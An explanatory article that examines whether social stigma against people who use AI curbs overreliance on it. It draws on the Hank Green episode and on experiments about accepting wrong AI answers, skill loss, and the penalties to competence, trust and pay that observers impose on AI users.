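# Social stigma as an informal check on overreliance on AI

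## What is overreliance on AI, and how could stigma check it?

Social stigma around AI use is a shared negative judgment of people who use artificial intelligence, most often chatbots such as ChatGPT, for writing, study or work. Observers see them as lazier, less competent or less trustworthy, and sometimes mock them in public. AI use can do harm when people accept its mistakes or let their own skills lapse. Stigma might reduce this harm, because people who expect scorn may rely on AI less or check its output more carefully, but they may also keep using it as before without telling anyone.

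Hank Green, an American science communicator behind the YouTube channels *SciShow* and *Crash Course*, ran into this problem in the summer of 2026. In a video from late July he said "I appreciate the pushback", a phrase chatbots often produce when a user objects, and viewers suspected that he was reading an AI-written script. Green said the line was his own, but the reaction led him to admit that he had been relying heavily on ChatGPT for research, according to Randolph's *Hank Green AI controversy raises questions for science communicators*. He had been working under deadline pressure, and ChatGPT found him papers very fast. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘I’m mortified’: YouTube star Hank Green apologizes for ChatGPT overuse*, reported that he also came to think the tool had hurt his work by keeping him from finding his own way into a topic. He had been a sharp public critic of AI throughout this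 period, according to Plagiarism Today's *The Hank Green AI Controversy* (2026).

Green apologised, paused several projects and published a policy on his own use of AI. Under it, no language model will write, edit or outline any part of his scripts, and he will never treat a model's output as a source. He can still use AI to look for papers.

If his account of the line is true, the audience punished him for something he had not done, but the punishment also exposed a dependence on AI that he himself judged harmful.

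### Reliance that helps and reliance that harms

Reliance on AI means letting its output decide or replace some of one's own work or judgment, which is often the reason for using it. Overreliance is reliance beyond the point where it serves the user or the people affected. In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) give the usual research definition, which is adopting an output that is wrong or delegating a task that one should have kept. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without comparing it with the patient's symptoms. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people typically overrely without meaning to. This makes it harder for stigma to act as a check, because disapproval works best on choices that people know they are making.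 The opposite failure, underreliance, is rejecting AI help that would have improved the result.

Suppose a bookkeeper has to classify 100 invoices with an AI assistant. Alone, she would get 70 right, and the assistant would get 80 right. Both are right on 55 invoices and both are wrong on 5. Only she is right on 15, and only the assistant is right on 25. If she accepts every suggestion, she gets 80 right but overrelies on the assistant, because she replaces 15 correct answers of her own with wrong ones. If she ignores the assistant, she gets 70 right and underrelies on it, because she misses 25 corrections. If she could always tell who was right when they disagreed, she would get 95 right.

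Researchers score the two failures separately, using two measures set out in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025). Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the user switches to the AI's answer when the user starts out wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the user keeps their own answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong. Suppose the bookkeeper switches in 20 of her 25 cases of the first kind and holds firm in 6 of her 15 cases of the second. Her scores are 0.8 and 0.4, and she gets 81 invoices right. That is more than the 70 she got right on her own or the assistant's 80, even though she gave up nine correct answers.

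A stigma that made her drop the assistant could therefore do harm. Compared with accepting every answer, she would recover 15 correct answers but lose 25. If the assistant got only 60 right, dropping it would be the better choice. Underreliance also happens in practice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions alongside AI systems, the teams missed 3.9 per cent of their chances to benefit from AI help. When they had started out right, AI misled them 1.7 per cent of the time. Medicine may be different. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that overreliance is the more serious error there, because caution is usually safe and a confidently wrong answer can lead to a wrong dose.

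### How good is the evidence of harm?

People often accept wrong answers from AI. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 participants puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions tempt the reader into a quick wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and the experimenters controlled whether its answers were right. According to the newsletter *The AI Mind Trick*, accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell about 15 points below the baseline when it was wrong. Participants accepted faulty reasoning 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled it 19.7 per cent of the time, according to the Ars Technica report quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Shaw and Nave found that incentives helped overall, but a faulty assistant still lowered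 accuracy.

Paying people for accuracy worked somewhat better in the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). Participants could answer a question or decline to, and the AI advice was usually wrong. Access to the advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" responses. When nothing was at stake, the AI group answered more questions than the group without AI but got fewer right, so some people must have abandoned answers they knew or could have worked out. When the experimenters paid for accuracy, participants relied on the AI less and overrode it more often.

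That result lends some support to the case for stigma, because it suggests that overreliance depends partly on motivation, which other people's opinions can provide. But the experimenters paid for correct answers, whereas stigma penalizes AI use whether or not the answer is right.

Another kind of harm appears only after the AI is removed. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments, and the second is the cleanest. They recruited 667 Americans online, tested them on three easy fraction problems and then set them eleven more. About half had GPT-5, a 2025 model, in a sidebar. It had been given every solution in advance, so participants could get the answer by asking, and the result depends little on the model's ability. The researchers then removed the assistant and set three final problems.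 Among the 585 people left after exclusions, the AI group solved 71 per cent of these and the control group 77 per cent.

Most of the loss was among the 61 per cent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints. The groups had started with similar scores, but people chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison cannot prove that asking for answers caused the drop. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the gap between the AI group and the controls was wider, at 76 per cent against 89 per cent. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) also describes an earlier trial, from the GPT-4 era, in which Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students unrestricted AI access during maths practice. Compared with the control group, these students did 48 per cent better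 in practice and 17 per cent worse in an unaided exam.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares two other trials with conflicting results. Shen and Tamkin found that software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a later quiz than those who learned it without AI. In a supervised trial of 211 participants, Contractor and Reyes found that AI access raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The participants who gained had mainly asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains when they no longer had access to it.

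How people use AI seems to matter more than how much they use it. In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who put more effort into solving puzzles themselves improved more. The number of times they asked for help was not associated with improvement after controlling for initial ability and independent effort. A social penalty that only reduces the number of requests could therefore leave the harm unchanged.

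There is less evidence on whether experts lose skills they already have. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence among clinicians and found one study, of colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced detection software. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of procedures before and 22.4 per cent after. The study was not randomised, and a change of season or in the mix of patients might explain part of the fall. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that the recent learning experiments do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss either. Liu and colleagues, for instance, tested people minutes after they had used the AI. So there is good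 evidence that people accept wrong answers from AI and that their unaided performance drops shortly after they use it, but only early evidence of lasting effects.

### Stigma as an informal check

A stigma is a shared negative judgment that attaches to a person because of a trait or practice. Chatbot use carries a stigma in an office where everyone knows that it looks lazy, but not in one where a single colleague dislikes it. The judgment need not be unanimous. Pearl (2026), in *YouTuber Hank Green Is Facing a Fan Revolt Over His AI Use*, found that many of Green's fans were supportive and others were furious. A stigma rests on a social norm, a shared expectation about behaviour that people enforce through approval and disapproval rather than law. The social penalty for breaking the norm is a loss of ratings, trust, pay or standing, which experiments can measure. Stigma also affects people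 who have never suffered the penalty, through image concern, which is a person's worry about what others will infer from their behaviour. Cobb (2026), in *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning*, reported that many other creators began to reconsider their own use of AI after the Green affair.

Disapproval can make people feel guilt, the sense that they did something bad, or shame, the sense that they are bad. Psychologists commonly associate guilt with apology and repair, and shame with withdrawal and hiding, though people often feel both at once. Both appear in Green's apology. He promised to change how he makes things, which sounds like guilt, but he also wrote that what scared him most was "ruining myself for people", which is closer to shame.

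Stigma is an informal check because nobody writes it down, has the job of enforcing it or hears appeals. A law names an offence and a court applies the punishment. An employer's rule works through a contract and a manager. Product design acts on the user directly, for example when a program makes people commit to their own answer before it displays the AI's. Stigma needs none of these and can operate where no rule exists. Chris Hall, writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), points out that no regulator or YouTube policy required the standards Green adopted, and that audiences hold such creators to account. This informality also has a drawback. In the entertainment business, neither disclosing AI use nor denying it reliably protects a person under suspicion, according to Axios' *AI is entertainment's scarlet letter* (2026).

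Disapproval restrains overreliance only if other people notice or suspect the AI use and think less of the user for it, and the user foresees this and responds by relying on AI less or more carefully. The user may instead conceal the use by hiding or denying it. Suppose, for illustration, that using AI on a task is worth 10 units to someone, and that using it openly carries a 50% chance of a reputational loss of 40 units. The expected loss is 20, which exceeds the benefit, so the person is better off not using AI openly. If the person can cut the chance of that loss to 10% with effort equivalent to 2 units, perhaps by rewording the text, the expected loss falls to 4. The effort and expected loss then total 6, which is less than the benefit, so hidden use is worthwhile.

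In general, if *b* is the benefit of using AI, *s* the social loss on discovery, *q* the chance of discovery when hiding and *c* the burden of hiding, a person will prefer hidden use to no use whenever *c* + *qs* < *b*. With the numbers above, the person uses AI openly while *s* is below 5, hides it between 5 and 80, and gives it up only beyond 80. If *c* were above 8, nobody would hide their use, and rising stigma would take people straight from open use to none. The ease of hiding therefore matters as much as the strength of the disapproval. This kind of penalty gives people a reason to check AI output carefully only if checking lowers the risk of discovery, by removing telltale errors, or if observers forgive careful users.

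### Four possible effects of a penalty

Suppose the bookkeeper accepts every suggestion, and her colleagues begin to sneer at her for using AI. She can respond in four ways.

| Effect | What she does | Invoices right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Less use | Drops the assistant | 70 |
| Better use | Keeps it and investigates each disagreement | Up to 95 |
| Hidden use | Accepts everything and tells nobody | 80 |
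| No change | Accepts everything openly | 80 |

Hidden use and no change give the same score here, but hidden use is worse for the office. Colleagues who do not know about the assistant have no reason to look for its mistakes and cannot show her how to use it better. Hidden use also looks like less use to an onlooker, because she stops mentioning AI in both cases. If fewer people in a survey admit to using AI, distinguishing less use from hidden use requires records of actual use or another measure that does not depend on candour. Outcomes can also be mixed. Green's policy promises less use in scriptwriting and better use in research, and viewers can follow the links to his sources but cannot watch him draft.

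One view is that stigma reduces harmful reliance, because people who expect to lose standing for relying on AI will rely on it less or check its work before anyone else does. The rival view is that stigma leads people to hide their AI use, so their organisations lose the chance to catch what goes wrong. Atlassian, a maker of workplace software, argues that workers stop talking about their AI use when they learn that admitting it gets them called "lazy".

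## How much are people penalised for using AI?

Atlassian bases this argument on an experiment it ran in spring 2026. It showed 961 American office workers an email summarising a business proposal and asked them to judge the colleague who had supposedly written it. Everyone read the same email, but some also read a note saying the colleague had used AI. These readers were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project.

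Academic researchers have found similar penalties in ratings of character, in trust and in pay. Most of them show all participants the same work, or the same description of a worker, and choose at random who hears that the worker used AI. If the two groups' responses differ by more than chance would produce, the mention of AI caused the difference.

### Lower ratings of competence and effort

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. In the first, 497 people imagined using either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard tool at work, and predicted what managers and coworkers would think of them. Those who imagined using AI expected to look lazier, more replaceable, less diligent and less competent, according to *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025). They also said they would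 be less likely to tell others about the tool.

A further 1,215 participants read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. They rated the employees with AI help as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than either of the other groups. The penalty was therefore not just for needing help. The researchers varied the employees' age, gender and occupation across 384 versions of the description, and the penalty did not depend on any of these.

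In the hiring experiment, 801 people completed a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Another 1,718 people, acting as managers, then chose between a candidate who used AI every day and one who never did, and earned more money if their candidate had done well. Managers who did not use AI tended to choose candidates who did not use it either, while managers who used it often were more likely to prefer the daily users.

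In the last experiment, 1,006 participants assessed candidates for either a manual task, such as writing notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. Participants who did not use AI tended to see candidates who did as lazier and less suited to the job, especially when the task was manual. For the digital task, where AI was clearly useful, the penalty disappeared and participants judged AI users slightly more suitable than non-users. The penalty therefore depends partly on whether using AI makes sense for the job.

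Software engineers also penalise each other for using AI. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,026 engineers reviewed the same Python code. The researchers presented its author as either a man or a woman, and as having used AI or not. *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that the author's average competence rating on an 11-point scale was 6.80 without AI and 6.18 with it, a drop of 9 per cent. The code itself scored about 7 both with and without AI.

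The standardised size of this effect, Cohen's *d*, was 0.31. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.31 means that a random rating of an author who did not use AI has about a 59 per cent chance of being higher than a random rating of an author who did, compared with 50 per cent if there were no penalty.

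The reviewers behind this average were sharply divided. Those who had not adopted the company's AI coding assistant took 0.90 points off authors who used AI, while those who had adopted it took off almost nothing. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), which found no penalty among engineers at Microsoft, gives the two effects as *d* = 0.46 and 0.02.

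Female authors also lost more than male authors for using AI, 0.83 points compared with 0.41. The largest penalty was the one male non-adopters gave women, at 1.79 points, or 26 per cent according to LeadDev's *Are you paying the AI competence penalty?* (2025). These figures suggest that male engineers face a smaller penalty, although Gai said in an interview for HR Reporter's *Competence penalty* that they escape it.

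Acar and colleagues say that older workers also face a larger penalty. The evidence for this is weaker, because the experiment that Çıtak describes varied the author's gender but not their age. A separate survey asked 919 engineers whether they agreed that a manager who knew about their AI use would think less of their coding. On a seven-point scale, engineers aged 32 and over averaged 1.96 and younger ones 1.77. Women averaged 1.96 and men 1.75. These gaps are real but small, and every group's average was near the bottom of the scale, so most engineers did not expect their manager to think much less of their coding.

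The minority who expected a penalty were less likely to use the assistant. Of those who expected almost no penalty, 61 per cent had adopted it, compared with 33 per cent of those who expected a large one. The association remained when the researchers controlled for other attitudes to AI, such as how hard the tool seemed to learn. But the causation might run the other way, since people who dislike AI may assume that their manager does too.

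Company records also show that only 41 per cent of 28,698 engineers used the assistant at all in 2024, although it came installed on every work device. These records cover only the company's own tool, so they would miss engineers who used other chatbots. The company's internal tests had found that the assistant raised productivity by up to 30 per cent, so some engineers may have been giving up useful help.

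### Less trust

People can think well of someone's ability and still hesitate to rely on them. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on trust with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives three of the results. Students trusted a professor 16 per cent less after learning that he or she graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less when the designers disclosed it.

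Trust still fell when the researchers tried gentler disclosures, such as saying that the person had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output. According to their paper in the management journal OBHDP (2025), it fell whether people disclosed by choice or because a rule required it.

Patients may react the same way. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, a 2026 experiment, 1,030 participants read advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to make an appointment with them. The penalty depended little on the doctor's demographics. Part of the gap may come from participants favouring doctors who said they never used AI, rather than penalising those who said they did.

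Schilke and Reimann disagree with the other researchers about who imposes the penalty. They found that a favourable view of technology reduced the loss of trust only slightly, and Reimann told Ober that even frequent AI users had less trust in people who disclosed using it. Among Gai's engineers, by contrast, the penalty disappeared when reviewers had adopted AI themselves. The results may differ because the studies used different measures. An engineer who uses AI knows that competent people use it too, but may still feel that a professor owes it to students to read their essays personally.

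Being exposed by someone else as an AI user reduces trust even more than disclosing it yourself. Schilke and Reimann conclude that being upfront may be the better policy, but that depends on how likely you are to be found out.

### Lower pay

In *The AI Penalty*, Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2026) found that people also set lower pay for workers who used AI than for those who did not. The result was consistent across 13 studies with 4,956 participants, and it held for different tasks, kinds of worker and forms of payment. It did not depend on participants thinking that the work was worse.

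Some of these participants set bonuses for real gig workers, people who do small paid jobs online. *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version with 11 studies and 3,846 participants, reports the amounts. In one comparison, the bonus was $0.35 for workers who used AI and $0.65 for those who did not, a cut of 46 per cent. In another, it was $2.28 against $3.27, a cut of 30 per cent. Participants did not impose the same penalty on workers who had help from another person.

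A client may pay less for work done with AI because they think it took less time, not to punish the worker. If AI halves the time a job takes, a worker who loses 30 per cent of the fee still earns 40 per cent more per hour. The loss is more serious for a worker who spent just as long on the job, perhaps checking what the AI produced, but whose client assumes it took less time.

Kim and colleagues also found that workers who kept creative control of the core task recovered most of the lost pay, and that employment contracts forbidding pay cuts offered some protection. Riedl, one of the researchers, advises workers to keep control of the core task and spell out exactly what they did, according to The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI*.

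### Paying to punish AI users

In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) tested whether people would give up their own money to punish someone for using AI, a sacrifice that calling a stranger lazy doesn't require.

The researchers first recruited 143 people in Britain to count emojis, such as frogs scattered among broccoli, in five picture grids. Each worker received £1 plus 20p for every correct count. Four workers had no AI. The rest could press a button to see an answer that Google's Gemini model had generated in advance. The researchers used only grids that Gemini had counted correctly, so the button always gave the right answer. Of the workers with a button, 89 knew that others would see how often they had pressed it, while 50 reported the number themselves.

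A second group of 491 people, from a sample representative of the UK population, then decided how much of the workers' bonuses to destroy. They looked at the grids to see how hard the counting was before deciding about 13 kinds of worker. One kind had no access to AI. Six kinds had used it on between zero and five grids, according to the researchers' records, and six had reported using it between zero and five times. Every worker had counted all five grids correctly and earned the full £1 bonus.

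Participants had 40p for each decision. Every penny they spent destroyed 5p of the worker's bonus, so destroying the whole £1 cost 20p. Nobody received the destroyed money, and participants kept whatever they did not spend. The researchers carried out one of the 13 decisions, chosen at random, so any decision could have real consequences.

| Times the worker used AI | Average share of bonus destroyed, use on record | Average share of bonus destroyed, use self-reported |
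|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Participants destroyed 36 per cent of the bonus of workers who had used AI on every grid, and about 10 per cent of the bonus of workers who had no access to it. Earlier experiments of this type also found that some people destroy others' money for no apparent reason. AI use therefore accounts for roughly 26 of the 36 percentage points.

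The average participant gave up about 7p to punish a worker who had relied on AI completely. The median participant paid 4p to destroy 20 per cent of that worker's bonus, so a minority of severe punishers pulled the average up. People who regularly used language models increased their punishment less as the worker's use of AI rose. Knowing more about the models or having a greater affinity for technology made no detectable difference.

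These amounts would deter some workers more than others. Someone who could count all five grids unaided would keep about 90p of the bonus by working alone and 64p by using AI for every grid. Someone who could count only three grids correctly would earn 60p by working alone and keep about 54p of it if participants treated them like other non-users. Using AI for the other two grids would leave them with 82p. In this example, the penalty discourages only unnecessary use of AI, as a check on overreliance should, but the researchers did not test whether workers would respond this way.

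The experiment also tested whether people believe a worker who denies using AI. Participants destroyed 11.5 per cent of the bonus when a worker reported no use, and 9.7 per cent when the records showed none. Niszczota and Grützner conclude that participants suspected that some of the workers who reported no use were lying. The difference was statistically clear in their main comparison of recorded and reported use, but this distrust cost workers less than 2 per cent of the bonus. They found no clear difference in penalty between workers who reported no use and workers who had no access to AI.

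The set-up may have increased even this small effect. Workers in the self-report group had to state a number, whereas someone hiding AI use at work can avoid mentioning it. Participants also saw the denials mixed in with other workers' admissions, which would have reminded them that a worker might be lying. Workers who reported using AI on all five grids lost slightly less than those whose records showed the same use.

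### Why do observers penalise AI use?

The simplest explanation is that observers think AI users are lazy. In Niszczota and Grützner's experiment, participants rated workers as lazier the more they had used AI, with a correlation of 0.49 when the use was on record. Participants who saw a worker as lazier also destroyed more of the worker's bonus, with a correlation of 0.43. The researchers caution that participants may have adjusted their ratings to fit how much they had destroyed.

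Observers may also lower their opinion of a worker's ability because they can infer less about it from the work. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, argue that AI reduces the effort and ability needed for a good result, so it becomes harder to tell how much of the result is due to the person. Suppose half of all engineers are strong, and that strong engineers write good code 90 per cent of the time and weak ones 30 per cent. If an engineer writes good code unaided, the chance that the engineer is strong rises from 50 to 75 per cent. If AI lets weak engineers write good code 90 per cent of the time as well, the chance stays at 50 per cent.

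An observer who reasons like this need not be prejudiced, and LeadDev includes a dissenting view that the inference is not unreasonable. But this reasoning cannot explain all the results. It gives no reason to think that an AI user is lazy, and in the example the observer's estimate never falls below the initial 50 per cent. It also does not explain by itself why women in Gai's experiment were penalised twice as much as men for the same code.

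A related explanation is that people think AI users deserve less credit. Kim and colleagues found that the judgments that AI users had put in less effort and had less agency, meaning that less of the central idea or creative contribution came from them, accounted for the lower pay. Effort cannot be the whole reason, because help from another person also saves effort and did not lead to the same pay cut. The finding about core tasks suggests that agency matters too. People seem to assume that an AI user has handed over the important part of the job, and they restore most of the pay when they learn that the worker did that part.

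Observers might also doubt the work itself. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers, describes an "effort heuristic", the habit of assuming that work is better if it took longer. It also notes that readers judge messages more harshly when they believe AI wrote them. But Gai's engineers rated the code almost equally in both groups. They could inspect it directly, whereas people who find quality harder to assess may rely more on guesses about effort.

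Another explanation is fairness. Niszczota and Grützner argue that people expect rewards to match effort, so a worker who gets the same bonus for pressing a button seems to have an unfair advantage. Envy of the bonus alone does not explain their results, because every worker had earned the same £1 and participants still destroyed more as AI use rose. The workers had not broken any rule either, since the researchers had given them the button. Participants punished them for using it even though it always produced the right answer.

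Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to legitimacy, the sense that a person is doing a job in the proper way. They argue that people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, and learn from the disclosure that this expectation has not been met. Distrust of AI itself is not enough to explain their results, because, according to Butler and colleagues, they found that people trusted a human who disclosed using AI less than they trusted an AI system doing the same task alone.

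These explanations predict different ways for workers to avoid the penalty. If observers mainly object to laziness, evidence of effort should help. Atlassian found some support for this. 51 per cent of readers would recommend a colleague who said that AI had helped to support the team and the client, compared with 43 per cent for one who said that it had saved time. Both figures were well below the result for a colleague who did not mention AI. If observers care about agency, workers have a reason to do the central part of the job themselves, which may also protect their skills. If observers see any AI use as illegitimate, careful users gain little by explaining what they did and have more reason not to mention it.

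### From experiments to careers

Most of these experiments used vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people or situations, so participants knew little about the person apart from their use of AI. Reif told Dolan that the penalty might be weaker between people who already know each other, and that her experiments cannot show how colleagues would react if someone with a reputation for hard work started using AI. A manager who has years of evidence about an employee has less reason to draw conclusions from one disclosure of AI use.

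The small stakes could bias the results in either direction. Participants who could spend at most 40p may have punished workers more freely than they would if it meant losing a good colleague. They also had no lasting relationship with the worker, so they had no reason to fear retaliation. But a small loss of standing could matter more in a career than in an experiment if it recurs at each review. Nobody can calculate a lifetime loss of earnings from a 9 per cent lower competence rating, because managers do not set salaries in proportion to such ratings.

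The experiments also remove much of the benefit of using AI, because they keep the work identical to isolate the penalty. Real employees use AI because they hope to produce more or better work, and an employee who loses some credit for each report may still gain overall by writing more reports. Tech.co's *AI Chatbots Have “No Significant Impact” on Hours or Pay* describes a study that found no significant effect of chatbots on workers' hours or earnings in any occupation it covered. A large average pay cut for AI users is therefore unlikely in those occupations, but productivity gains could be offsetting a penalty.

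Some penalties do not involve pay. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* reports that coworkers are less willing to help a colleague they see as dependent on AI. Freelancers are more exposed to penalties than most employees, because public reviews and platform scores affect whether they get their next job. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* suggests that this gives them a particular reason to conceal AI use.

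For promotions, there are individual accounts but no comparable experiments. The Next Web describes an employee whose managers came to assume that AI had done all his good work, and who thinks this stalled his promotion. To find out how common such cases are, researchers would need to follow employees for years and record who used AI, which managers knew, and how good the work was.

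## Does the penalty fall on careless use, and who pays it?

An employee who verifies every AI answer and one who copies answers without reading them can both lose standing when a manager learns that they use AI. A useful check on overreliance would penalize the careless employee more than the careful one. For that to happen, observers would have to care how a person used AI, notice when someone had used it, and avoid punishing people who had not.

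### Does careful use earn a lighter penalty?

In six studies reported in *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025), 3,935 British participants judged people who had handed a task to AI. The tasks ranged from writing computer code and daily schedules to writing love letters, apologies and wedding vows. Participants thought less of AI users across many of these tasks, but the effect was strongest for personal messages and much weaker for coding and scheduling. They saw people who used AI for personal messages as lazier and as less caring, authentic and trustworthy.

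According to the preprint, the researchers also varied whether the person used AI as a tool or handed over the whole task, and whether they acknowledged using it. The penalty for personal messages remained even when users finished the task themselves, gave good reasons for using AI and were open about it. It also remained when the writing was good, according to Collins in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*. Collins mentions a newlywed who was deeply hurt to discover that her partner had used ChatGPT to write his wedding vows.

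Her reaction may be fair. Vows have no wrong answers, so checking the output more carefully would not have helped. If she wanted the words to be her partner's own, he relied on AI too much by delegating a task he should have done himself. But a check on mistakes would need to be strongest where mistakes do the most damage. Code that nobody has read can fail in use, yet using AI for coding drew little blame.

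People distinguish between heavy and light use. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) reports Glikson and Asscher's finding that people were less willing to forgive someone whose apology was written with AI, but that the effect was weaker if the sender had used AI only to translate the message or correct its grammar. Punishment also rose with AI use in Niszczota and Grützner's emoji-counting experiment. However, Schilke and Reimann found that even admitting to proofreading with AI reduced trust.

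Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026), in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, showed 547 participants an email or social media post in favour of remote work. Participants learned that the sender had written it alone, had used AI to refine it, or had let AI write all of it without oversight. They generally found messages involving AI less trustworthy, less authentic and less worth relying on. They also said people should disclose AI use, although they gave lower ratings to the messages that disclosed it.

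How much someone uses AI is a poor guide to how carefully they use it. The emoji counters who lost the most money had relied on a button that was always right. By the same logic, someone who has AI draft a whole report and then verifies every claim could lose more standing than someone who copies one false statistic without checking.

### Do readers notice AI use?

In these experiments, observers knew about the AI because the researchers told them. Zhu and Molnar tested what happens when nobody mentions it. They asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was either a thank-you message from a close friend, an application for a job as a nanny, a data analyst's cover letter or feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT generated all the emails, but participants received different information about who wrote them. They then rated Alex on ten traits, including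 sincerity, intelligence and diligence. In the table, 0 is the average across all participants.

| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote the email alone | 0.39 |
| Nothing about authorship | 0.43 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| AI wrote the whole email | −0.94 |

The penalty for known AI use was very large, with Cohen's *d* of 1.69, compared with 0.31 for the competence penalty among software engineers. But participants who knew nothing about authorship thought as well of Alex as those who believed Alex had written every word. Participants reminded that AI might be involved gave a score only about a fifth of the way from the human result to the AI result, as if they put the chance of AI use at 19 per cent. Yet 46 per cent of the whole sample had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. Molnar, writing in The Conversation about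 two experiments with more than 1,300 participants, reports that people who often used AI themselves were no more suspicious by default.

This gives AI users a strong reason to keep quiet. When someone admits that AI wrote the email, their score drops by 1.37, from 0.43 to −0.94. Someone who says nothing loses only if the recipient finds out. Even if being found out lowers the score by one and a half times as much as admitting it, saying nothing has the smaller expected loss unless the chance of being found out is greater than two in three.

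Some readers are more suspicious than others. Molnar told PsyPost that instructors' vigilance about AI can turn into paranoia, and that what feels routine in universities may not reflect how people think elsewhere. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, explains that when readers believe some of the material comes from AI but cannot tell which, they grow distrustful and may come to suspect any book.

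Disclosing AI use may sometimes increase trust. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers trusted a research abstract more when they learned that its author had used AI. Without any disclosure, they often became suspicious, even of abstracts written without AI. This conflicts with Schilke and Reimann's results, perhaps because readers of research already expect some AI help with the prose and mainly want it disclosed.

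Undetected AI use can also improve a writer's reputation. In the main study in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their political opinions. An AI model then wrote its own version from each writer's rating of the issue, notes or full paragraph. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their view, but changed it only 23 per cent of the time, usually slightly. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63 per cent of cases.

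Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without being told about any AI use. On a 100-point scale, they rated the AI-assisted versions 23 points more informative and almost 10 points clearer. Writers also seemed more competent to them when AI had helped. With AI, the odds that readers would place a writer in a higher education bracket were about five times as high, and the odds that they would take the writer for a native English speaker were about four times as high.

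A further experiment tested whether these impressions affected decisions about money. In each round, each of 802 readers had 20p and could send some of it to the writer of a paragraph, who would receive three times that amount and could return a share. Readers sent 1.56p more to writers who had AI help than to those who didn't. The difference was largest, at 2.49p, for paragraphs in which AI had most changed how the writer came across.

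Schilke and Reimann found the opposite when people knew about the AI, so using it can help or hurt a person depending on whether others find out. Most writers in the main study had also accepted the AI's text unchanged, so carelessness did not prevent the benefit.

### How people spot AI writing, and how others disguise it

Untrained readers distinguish AI text from human text little better than chance in controlled tests, according to Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) in *Contextuality and Contradictions*. However, they cite research in which people who often wrote with ChatGPT detected its text accurately. Their own study, from November 2026, examines the signs people use to spot AI text in everyday life, using 74 surveys from school and university students in Vermont and 11,882 cases in which Wikipedia editors had flagged a page as AI-generated.

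More than 90 per cent of the students believed they could recognise AI writing at least sometimes, but they disagreed about the signs. Some looked for flowery language and others for plain language. Some took grammatical errors as a sign of AI, while others were suspicious if there were none. The students commonly associated AI with neutral, unemotional writing, whereas the Wikipedia editors associated it with enthusiasm and promotion.

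Morgenstern and colleagues argue that people flag writing that doesn't suit its setting, such as stiff prose in a chat or gushing prose in an encyclopedia. They did not test whether the flags were correct. Such flagging might catch some careless users, because someone who pastes a promotional paragraph into Wikipedia has probably not edited it much. But it would also catch a newcomer who wrote the paragraph without AI and does not know the house style.

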